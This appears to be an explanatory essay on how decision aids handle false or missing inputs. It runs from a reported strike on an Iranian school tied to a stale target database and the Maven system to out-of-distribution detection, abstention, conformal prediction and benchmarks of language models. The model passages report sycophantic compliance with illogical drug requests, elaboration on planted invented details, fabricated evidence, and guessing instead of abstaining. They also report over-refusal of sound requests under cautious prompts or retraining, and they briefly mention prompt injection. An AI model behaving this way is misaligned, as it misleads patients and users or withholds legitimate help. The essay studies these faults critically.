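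In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was near its end, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). It had still not been released on 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the campaign for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The government has not directly accepted responsibility, and Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

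The UN mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that it was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by a strike on the base next door. This is consistent with the account of a wrong entry but does not prove it. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

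### The disputed role of Maven

The Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and lets officers plan strikes in a single program. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits it with helping US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. The system included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

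Sources disagree about whether any of this contributed to the strike on the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. The law professor Rebecca Crootof makes a related argument in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), and treats the strike as part of a pattern that includes earlier American attacks on civilians in Afghanistan. O'Connor, however, cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

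Just Security suggests a possibility between these positions. If Maven took in the old target codes without verifying them, the software did not create the error but may have made it look as though analysis supported it. That seems plausible, but nobody outside the inquiry can confirm it. The bad entry certainly predated Maven's use in this war. Published accounts don't establish whether Maven put the school forward, ranked it, or merely displayed what the database contained. In March, DefenseScoop reported Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. That does not settle the question, because an officer with little time per target would have seen the same wrong label.

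### Flagging an error without correcting it

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to Bloomberg reporting that The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarized in September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information that might show civilian activity near a target, and has tightened procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

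Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself, and Pentagon officials say it neither selects nor removes targets on its own. A flag in Maven is more useful than the analyst's 2019 note because it appears in the program where officers plan strikes. But somebody has to investigate the flag and then change the database. Until then, every other program or person that consults the database gets the old label, which may well remain there after the flag is gone.

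Letting software overwrite the record is risky. A language model might rely on what it learned in training instead of the record, as in the trials with altered film tables, and open sources can be forged. An army that knew its enemy consulted online maps could label an ammunition depot as a school. For a planned strike, a sensible compromise would be for a flag to suspend the target automatically until a person decides which source is right. The military might miss an opportunity during the delay, but a strike on a school cannot be undone.

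### The regress argument

A satellite image can correct a database, but only if the image has the right date and coordinates and the painted rectangle in it is a sports field. Checking those things requires further sources, which somebody could also question. The chain of checks either never ends, returns to a source already used, or stops at something nobody has checked. Ancient Greek sceptics used this argument, now called the regress argument, against any claim to knowledge.

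It follows from this argument that a decision aid can never prove beyond any possible error that its inputs are true, but not that a person must complete the check, because people can't prove it either. The officers who planned the Minab strike relied on a database. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel, who were not using AI.

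People manage to know a good deal in spite of the regress, and independence is much of the reason. Suppose that a database holds 1,000 targets and 20 of the entries are stale. An analyst checks each one against a recent image and misjudges 5 percent of them, in either direction (invented figures). If those mistakes have nothing to do with the errors in the database, the check has these results:

| Entries | Number | Analyst disagrees | Analyst agrees |
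|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Accurate | 980 | 49 | 931 |

The check reduces the number of undetected stale entries from 20 to 1, but it produces 68 disagreements to investigate, most of them false alarms. A second independent check of the same quality would have a 5 percent chance of missing the remaining stale entry. Each additional check lowers the risk further, but never to zero.

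Suppose that the analyst sees the label "naval facility" before opening the image and, when the label is stale, accepts it half the time. Ten stale entries then remain instead of one. The analyst still looks at every image, and the official record still shows that a person checked every target, but the check is much less independent. The same thing would happen if a language model received the label along with the image and relied on the label more than the image. Hiding the label until the analyst or the model has given an assessment would take very little effort.

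Unlike a fixed set of sensors, a person can look for kinds of evidence that no designer planned for. At NORAD in 1960, for example, the staff could consider where Khrushchev was. Software that searches maps and websites can now do some of this too, so the person's advantage is a matter of degree, and it depends on whether the reviewer has time to look.

The result of an action can provide evidence independent of the original record. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing military tasks. He was less concerned with whether a human or a machine decides than with "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

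## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

Often there is no independent source to check an input against, but software can still make a weaker check by measuring how closely the input resembles the model's training data. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those data, such as a child's scan given to a model trained on scans of adults. The model's answer to such an input usually looks no different from its other answers.

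Most detectors score unfamiliarity either by the model's own confidence or by the input's distance from the training data.

### Low confidence as a warning

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It usually gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A classifier for cats and dogs might give a clear photo 0.97 for cat and 0.03 for dog, and a blurred one 0.55 and 0.45. The simplest detector treats the highest probability as the model's confidence and flags any input for which that confidence is below a threshold.

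A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" must divide its probability between them even when the photo shows an aeroplane. Its confidence can be high if the aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence measures doubt about which known label fits, not about whether any of them does. They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let through 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based detectors also let through more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images. Familiar images that showed several objects often had low confidence because more than one label was right.

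A classifier can be more confident about unfamiliar medical images than about familiar ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. One of its classifiers identified instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it labelled something a "grasper", its confidence averaged 79 percent in familiar video and 94 percent in video of robotic operations on pigs' kidneys, with instruments that were not in its training data. The classifier apparently used "grasper" for instruments that fitted no other class. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns that, in cancer diagnosis, a tumour type absent from the training data may similarly receive a confident label.

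### Distance from the training data

A detector can instead measure how far an input lies from the average of the training data. Simply counting standard deviations in each measurement would ignore the way measurements vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936 for comparing skulls, takes this into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measurements, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones rise and fall together. Take two standardised measurements, x and y, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is r, the formula becomes:

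D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose the measurements are the height and weight of children of the same age, with a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure). A child who is 2 standard deviations above average in both has this squared distance:

(4 − 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19 ≈ 4.2

For a child 2 standard deviations above average in height and 2 below in weight, it is:

(4 + 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19 = 80

Each value is fairly ordinary by itself, since about one child in twenty is that far from the average height. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about one child in eight would score 4.2 or more, and practically none would score 80. The formula works like a rule that checks whether fields are consistent with each other, but nobody has to write the rule. Like a large residual from a sensor, a high score doesn't identify its cause.

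For images, detectors usually apply the formula to features, the numbers that a neural network computes just before it assigns a label. Each class has its own average, and the score is the distance from the image's features to the nearest average.

The table gives some of Gutbrod and colleagues' results for unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, such as brain scans showing a different disease. Each score is an AUROC, the probability, as a percentage, that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing.

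| Detector | Cell images | Surgical video | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer of features | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |

The best result in the table overstates how well the method would work in a hospital, because the researchers used unfamiliar images to help set the layer weights, and a hospital wouldn't have those images in advance. The detector also seems to respond mainly to differences in scanners and staining. It did much worse on a set of cell images that came from the same scanner and institution as the familiar ones and differed only in cell type. On everyday photographs, confidence-based methods tend to beat distance-based ones, so good results in one field don't reliably predict results in another.

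### What familiar data cannot teach

Measuring distance helps only if the network's features capture what makes the input unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, and its features for the two almost coincided. The Mahalanobis detector scored 54 on the same scale.

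One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to add a class for "anything else". The researchers tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised that bottles and cans were neither keyboards nor porcupines, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training another model to give low-confidence answers on a collection of odd images improved detection in most tests, but cut its accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images. Performance improved only slowly as models got larger.

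Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when training can produce a reliable detector. They defined detection as learnable if some training procedure, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector, whichever of the permitted kinds of unfamiliar input turn up later. They proved that detection is not learnable in several situations, including many where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

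Suppose that 10 percent of familiar inputs and 10 percent of unfamiliar ones look exactly alike, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If 1 percent of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, the best detector accepts the lookalikes and is wrong about 0.1 percent of all inputs. If 99 percent are unfamiliar, the best detector rejects the lookalikes and is again wrong about 0.1 percent, while a detector that accepted them would be wrong about 9.9 percent. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they are the same in both cases, and the training procedure has to produce the same policy for both, however much data it has.

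Removing the overlap isn't always enough either. But Fang and colleagues found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends their theory to AUROC and repeats this conclusion.

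These results rule out a general guarantee, but a hospital only needs a detector for the unfamiliar inputs it is likely to receive, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine or of patients with metal implants. Its staff would have to list those inputs and test the detector on examples of them.

### Chow's rule for abstention

Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or another process. An aid that abstains more often lets fewer errors through but leaves people with more of the work. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives a rule for the best balance between errors and abstentions.

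Let an error cost 1, a correct answer cost nothing and an abstention cost d. If the model's top answer is right with probability p, the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Answering is worthwhile when this is no more than d:

p ≥ 1 − d

Suppose a radiologist's review costs a tenth as much as a wrong diagnosis. Then d is 0.1, and the aid should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.9. At a confidence of 0.95, answering has an expected cost of 0.05, half the cost of a review. At 0.8, the expected cost is 0.2, twice the cost of a review. If a review cost more than half as much as an error, an aid choosing between two diagnoses would never abstain, because one of them always has a probability of at least 0.5.

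The rule needs the true probability that the answer is right, but *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* notes that this is usually unavailable. In practice, an aid uses the model's confidence score instead. Suppose a model's confidence score is 0.95 for each of 100 patients, but it is right about only 70 of them. With d at 0.1, the aid answers every time and the total loss is 30, whereas abstaining every time would have given a loss of 10.

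A classifier can report higher confidence on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. With a threshold of 0.9, Chow's rule would accept a typical "grasper" label in the unfamiliar robotic surgery video, where confidence is 94 percent, and reject a typical one in the familiar video, where it is 79 percent. A language model can also decline in words or dispute the question, but whether a classifier's answer is accepted depends entirely on the reported confidence.

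Designers can correct overconfidence by calibration, which means adjusting a model's reported probabilities to match results on cases whose answers are known. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent of them are right. The adjustment remains reliable only while new cases resemble the ones used to make it. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, built five models of kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. On patients from the same hospital, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was at most about 2 percentage points after the best correction. On 97 patients from Boston, the gap was 68 to 76 points.

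This was an extreme test. Kidney disease affected 62.5 percent of the Indian patients and 24 percent of those in Boston. The Boston records also lacked 7 of the 24 fields, which Eniolade filled with typical values from India. The result shows how completely a calibration can fail, but it provides little evidence about how a carefully adapted model would perform.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right label. A simple version for a guarantee of 90 percent works as follows:

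1. Set aside 99 cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new case, include every label that would score 0.7 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

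If the model gives a patient 0.55 for eczema, 0.35 for psoriasis and 0.10 for melanoma, the set contains eczema and psoriasis.

The new case and the 99 earlier ones give 100 scores, and if there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case it is within the cutoff and the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds for any model, however overconfident, because a bad model produces a higher cutoff and larger sets.

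The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. New patients from another clinic break this assumption. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. The guarantee held on new images from those clinics and failed on images from two others. It also failed when the researchers changed only the proportion of images with tumours. Repeating the calibration with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but a hospital would need experts to label such images for every new setting.

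Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all patients. In a test on seven skin conditions, the sets contained the correct diagnosis more often than average for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, which is far more dangerous to miss. An aid with two possible diagnoses could meet a 90 percent guarantee by listing both for 90 percent of patients and giving everyone else a single wrong diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore advise against having an aid answer only when the set has one label, because the guarantee doesn't cover single-label sets taken separately.

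In the kidney study, sets meant to contain the right label 90 percent of the time did so for only 21 to 25 percent of the Boston patients. One model gave every patient a single label and was right for 23.7 percent, exactly the share who had kidney disease, so it had probably diagnosed everyone with it.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested models for eight supply-chain tasks on business records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Although all eight models went through the same upheaval, the drop in the share of prediction sets that contained the true answer ranged from 0.1 to 77 percentage points. Statistical tests on the whole stream of data detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to the size of the drop. The largest drops tended to occur in models that relied heavily on a single field,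 especially one whose old values rarely recur, such as a transaction number. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just eight tasks and one model that relied heavily on a single field showed almost no drop.

Designers can also screen out unfamiliar inputs before relying on the guarantee. The lung-cancer system in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* does this for tissue slides, and its best detector reached an AUROC of 96. That detector used class probabilities, the kind of score that did badly in OpenMIBOOD. The difference may lie in the network, since an ordinary version without the system's additions never reached 90 percent precision (the share of its flags that were right).

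### Rare errors and false alarms

A detector that performs well in a balanced test can still produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inputs are bad, and that a detector catches 90 percent of bad inputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones:

- Bad inputs flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Good inputs flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

That makes about 59 flags, of which 9 are right, or 15 percent. One bad input gets through.

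Catching all 10 bad inputs would raise the share of correct flags to only 17 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent, because nearly all the inputs are good and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If 100 of the 1,000 inputs were bad, the original detector's flags would be right 67 percent of the time. A test set with equal numbers of good and bad inputs therefore overstates how often a flag will be right when bad inputs are rare.

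In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) studied a model that a cancer centre in Houston was already using to outline the liver on CT scans. Three readers judged its outlines on 400 routine scans and found 13 failures, mostly in patients whose livers were enlarged or full of cysts or tumours. The researchers then tested six failure detectors.

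The best detector used five versions of the network, each trained on a different selection of the data. All five outlined the liver, and the detector flagged the scan if too little of the outlines' surfaces agreed to within 2 mm.

| Detector | Failures caught, of 13 | False alarms, of 387 good outlines | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between surfaces | 13 | about 46 | 22% |
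| Highest class probability | 7 | about 77 | 8% |

With the surface detector, staff would have had to check about 59 scans instead of 400 to find every failure. That is a useful saving, even though 46 of the flags were false alarms. These false alarms would be much more harmful if each one delayed an operation.

Thirteen failures are too few to show that the detector never misses. A detector that missed one failure in five would still catch 13 in a row about 5 percent of the time. The study reports a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for the share caught, but that interval comes from resampling the same 13 scans, which include no misses. On 100 scans from outside institutions, the detector caught all 5 failures and wrongly flagged about 22 of the 95 good outlines. The five networks are also not independent, since they share a design and most of their training data.

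### Unfamiliar does not mean invalid

Bennett and colleagues looked for model failures rather than unfamiliar inputs. This is probably the better target, because how familiar an input looks does not establish whether it is true.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | 70 kg, from this morning's weighing | 70 kg, from a chart four months out of date |
| Looks unfamiliar | a heart-surgery patient, in a model from a hospital without heart surgery | 70 kg, entered for a two-week-old baby |

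In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) studied 44,837 intensive-care patients at three Dutch hospitals, one of which performs no heart surgery. For each hospital they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the record is unlike the training data. They compared the errors for patients at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital with many heart-surgery patients, using OLVG's own autoencoder and the one from the hospital without heart surgery. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.48, and it rose to 0.87 when heart-surgery patients were left out. Much of the apparent unfamiliarity came from the type of operation patients had undergone rather than from errors in their records.

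Unfamiliarity also did not reliably predict error. The researchers used each hospital's model to predict which patients of a third hospital would die or return to intensive care within a week of leaving it. Among heart-surgery patients there, 2.2 percent did. The model from the hospital without heart surgery predicted 6.0 percent on average. The OLVG model predicted 8.5 percent, which was further off even though OLVG had many heart-surgery patients, but it was better at ranking these patients by risk. All the models did worse on the least familiar 1 percent of records.

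False entries can make a record look more familiar. Someone who guesses a weight will probably enter a typical one, and a record in which every field equals the average has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. Software has a similar effect when it fills an empty field with the median of the training data, as Eniolade did with the Boston records. A detector that scores the record afterwards receives seven ordinary values that nobody measured. It should therefore also receive a list of the filled-in fields, or score the record before the software fills them.

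## Whether language models question false or missing information

A novelty detector can flag an unusual record, but it cannot explain what is wrong with it or ask for the information needed to resolve the problem. A language model can in principle do both, because it has learned from a wide range of text and can reply in writing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. A completeness rule would catch the missing weight only if somebody had designed a form with a weight field. A language model can infer from the question that the dose depends on the dog's weight, and ask for it.

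A language model can also compare a claim with general knowledge. A false premise is an untrue statement that a question or request takes for granted. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a question about a 70-year-old mother with advanced lymphoma whose companions have told her that no treatment will be done at this stage. The writer asks what to expect. Some advanced lymphomas are curable, but checking for malformed fields or against a list of permitted values would not catch the error. The chatbot in the example gave advice on palliative care without correcting the mistake.

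### Trained to be agreeable

Companies train chatbots partly on human feedback, which makes the kinds of answers people rate highly more likely. *Helpful, harmless, honest*, a critique of this method, points out that a chatbot can easily appear more helpful by assuming the user is right. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, separated sycophancy from ignorance by testing models on facts they could already recall. In earlier work, five models had matched the brand and generic names of common drugs almost perfectly. The researchers then gave each model 50 requests, one per pair of names, that treated the two names as different drugs. One such request asked why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all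 50 requests. Meta's Llama 3 70B, the most resistant model, refused 21.

Telling the models that they could refuse raised refusals to 32 of 50 for GPT-4 and 31 of 50 for GPT-4o. Adding a cue to recall how the two names were related raised both counts to 47. That cue has the same weakness as a written rule, because someone must predict which fact will matter.

Further training on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals improved responses to a wider range of requests. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and 79 of them gave the right reason. Responses also improved for requests about singers, writers and places with two names. However, the retrained GPT-4o-mini turned down 5 of 20 sensible requests, and a retrained Llama model turned down 8. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance, but that seems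 too favorable for a tool that a pharmacist would use all day.

### Invented details and cancer myths

Most false information reaches a medical aid as one wrong detail in an otherwise ordinary case. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted invented details in short clinical cases and counted how often models elaborated on them. They found rates of 50 to 82 percent, depending on the model and the prompt. A cautionary prompt cut the average rate from 66 to 44 percent, and GPT-4o's rate from 53 to 23 percent. Lowering the randomness of the output made no significant difference.

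The same group later tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts based on discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Performance varied by model. HIT Consultant (2026) warns that software that summarises patient records might amplify an error instead of catching it. A later reader could then mistake the summary for an independent source. *Medical LLMs exposed to prompt injection risks* describes how documents can also carry hostile instructions meant to manipulate a model.

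Zhu's team began studying false premises after an evaluation in which three cancer physicians rated answers to 25 patients' questions without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged 4.13 out of 5, and those from licensed medical social workers averaged 3.20. But the physicians noticed that the models often answered a question without correcting the misconception in it.

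Researchers collected 994 myths about cancer and used language models to write patient questions that assumed the myths were true. They kept questions that a model had answered without pointing out the false premise, and physicians checked a selection of these. On the final 585 questions, GPT-5 fully corrected the premise 42.1 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet 40.0 percent. GPT-4o did so only 5.8 percent of the time, partly because about half of the candidate questions were ones it had already failed. Because the test includes only questions that at least one model had failed, these figures probably understate how often models would correct ordinary patients.

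### Missing facts

AbstentionBench tests whether models abstain from answering when a question has no definite answer. It draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Some lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, and others concern things nobody knows. Saying "I don't know", asking for clarification and pointing out the problem all count as abstention. For several datasets, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" (an invented example).

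Models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical cases with some of the patient's details left out. Of these tests, MediQ most closely resembles the situation of a dosing aid that lacks a patient's current weight. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Llama with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that larger models did no better.

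Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse than the ordinary models from which they were made. In the two reasoning models tested, reasoning training reduced abstention (declining to answer) by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science. Some answers used invented values for the missing facts. The written steps often expressed doubt before a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that such models register internally that a problem cannot be solved but do not abstain.

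Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct final answers. Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while answering that the weight is missing earns nothing. Under Chow's rule, with a large penalty for errors and a small one for abstaining, the same guess would be a bad choice.

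The models in this benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and the small language model that graded the answers was right in 88 percent of the cases people checked. The benchmark also gives full credit for a vague "it depends", so it doesn't show whether a model that holds back from a definite answer would then ask for the right fact.

### Results from 2026

Language models have improved most clearly at questioning outright nonsense. BullshitBench tests this with questions that use real terminology but make no sense. Three judge models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance, according to Arena. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Towards the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to push back more than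 70 percent of the time, well ahead of GPT and Gemini. One of the judges is a Claude model, but the other two come from OpenAI and Google.

Plausible falsehoods are harder for language models to catch. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested models on 350 open-ended questions about quantum computing and 350 questions with false premises. One false premise was that Shor's algorithm, which factors numbers, solves a much wider class of hard problems.

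| Model | Open-ended questions | False premises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.4% | 64.9% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 17 points on open-ended questions and by about half as much on questions with false premises. Knowing the subject better helps a model notice errors in a question, but evidently not enough.

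*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims and varied how firmly the user believed each one. The queries ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. Switching on reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false claims. When the user demanded an article, the models failed to challenge 37 to 70 percent of false claims.

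The difference in tasks may explain why reasoning produced a small gain here but losses in AbstentionBench. A model that reasons at greater length may recall a fact that refutes a false claim, but reasoning can't supply missing information such as the weight of somebody's dog. Both studies also found that reasoning made answers more definite. On claims that were partly true, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B fell from 25.7 to 7.9 percent. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two models had supported false claims. In 57 percent of them, the written reasoning contained expressions of uncertainty, and in about 12 percent the model had fabricated evidence.

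Models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they make up answers to questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up answers to 69 percent of 110 such questions, 56 percentage points more than a comparable Llama model. It wrongly declined only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable questions.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, September 2026) tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something invented, such as a treatment protocol that does not exist. About 90 percent of the 500 answers contained some unsupported element, mostly a citation that the researchers could not verify. Only 65 answers, or 13 percent, contained an error that might change a patient's treatment. The way the researchers coded the answers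 largely limited these errors to the 225 answers to questions with an invented element, so at most 29 percent of those answers contained one. Across all 100 questions, the models' rates of such errors ranged from 10 to 16 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 had no statistically clear advantage over the older GPT-4o.

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores may understate what the best ones can now do. The evidence so far suggests that models have become much better at questioning nonsense and modestly better at questioning plausible falsehoods, but there is no comparable evidence that they have improved at asking about missing patient details.

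### Warnings, retrieved documents and second models

A hospital can change a model's instructions so that it challenges more false premises, but the model may then challenge sound questions too. Zhu's team measured this with 150 questions that language models had flagged as containing false premises but physicians had judged to be sound. A cautious prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on the cancer myths from 41 to 88 percent according to the paper's table, or to 80 percent according to its text. The share of sound questions that the model challenged rose from 4 to 32 percent.

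How much this matters depends on how common false premises are. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false premises in about 13. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 21 percent. At 13 percent, 1,000 questions would include 130 with false premises and 870 without. The table applies Zhu's rates to these questions. The "agent team" is a group of GPT-4o instances that discuss a case as doctors, and the monitor is another instance told to look for false premises.

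| System | False premises corrected, of 130 | Sound questions wrongly challenged, of 870 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cautious prompt | 114 | 278 |
| GPT-4o agent team | 3 | 87 |
| GPT-4o agent team with monitor | 105 | 566 |

With the prompt, Gemini corrects 61 more false premises but also makes about 243 more wrong challenges, or four for each extra correction. This is worthwhile when an uncorrected false premise would lead a patient to forgo a cure, but not when the question is about something minor, such as parking at the clinic. Both sets of questions are unusually difficult, so the numbers would differ in real use.

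It is also possible to estimate whether the prompt improved Gemini's ability to tell false premises from true ones or just lowered the threshold for objecting. A standard measure from signal detection theory is d′:

d′ = z(share of false premises caught) − z(share of sound questions challenged)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the model objects equally often to both kinds of question. For Gemini without and with the cautious prompt:

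−0.23 − (−1.75) = 1.52

1.17 − (−0.47) = 1.64

The two values are close, so the prompt mainly made the model more likely to object to either kind of question. GPT-4o, however, became somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart when given its own cautious prompt. It challenged 12 percent of each kind without the prompt, for a d′ of zero, and its d′ rose to 0.70 with the prompt. The prompt in AbstentionBench, which described situations that call for abstention, increased correct abstentions without significantly increasing wrong ones. How much a cautious prompt increases wrong objections or abstentions therefore depends on the task and the prompt.

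Retrieved documents and separate checking models might be expected to help more, since they bring in evidence. Wang's team gave checkers individual premises already extracted from the questions and asked whether each was true. Some premises came from questions about cancer, and others were simple facts from Wikidata, an online database. MiniCheck is a model built for fact-checking.

| Checker and evidence | Cancer: false rejected | Cancer: true accepted | Wikidata: false rejected | Wikidata: true accepted |
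|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, no documents | 97% | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |
| MiniCheck, four passages | 99% | 10% | 97% | 40% |

Several of these checkers come close to rejecting everything, which would score 100 percent on false premises and zero on true ones. Giving Llama four relevant passages nearly doubled the share of true premises it accepted, but giving it every available passage reduced its acceptance of true cancer premises to 16 percent. Extra reasoning also made Gemini reject more true claims about cancer. Wang and colleagues conclude that checkers reject what they cannot verify. They estimate that when 13 percent of questions contain false premises, answering without checking the premises gives better overall results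 than any of the methods for catching false ones. Their estimate gives equal weight to a missed false premise and a needless correction, which would be wrong for a cancer clinic.

A decision aid should distinguish unconfirmed claims from false ones. No public document can confirm that a particular patient stopped taking a drug last week, and a checker that treats the claim as an error for that reason will annoy the patient, who knows whether it is true. If the checker reported the claim as unconfirmed, the aid could ask the patient or look in the pharmacy's records.

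A second model is also a less independent check than it may appear. In the dental test, serious errors clustered strongly by question, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the models all failed on the same questions. Some of this clustering comes from the scoring, because only certain questions could produce a serious error. But the models came from five different companies, so if they do tend to make the same mistakes, even a model from another company would be a weak check.

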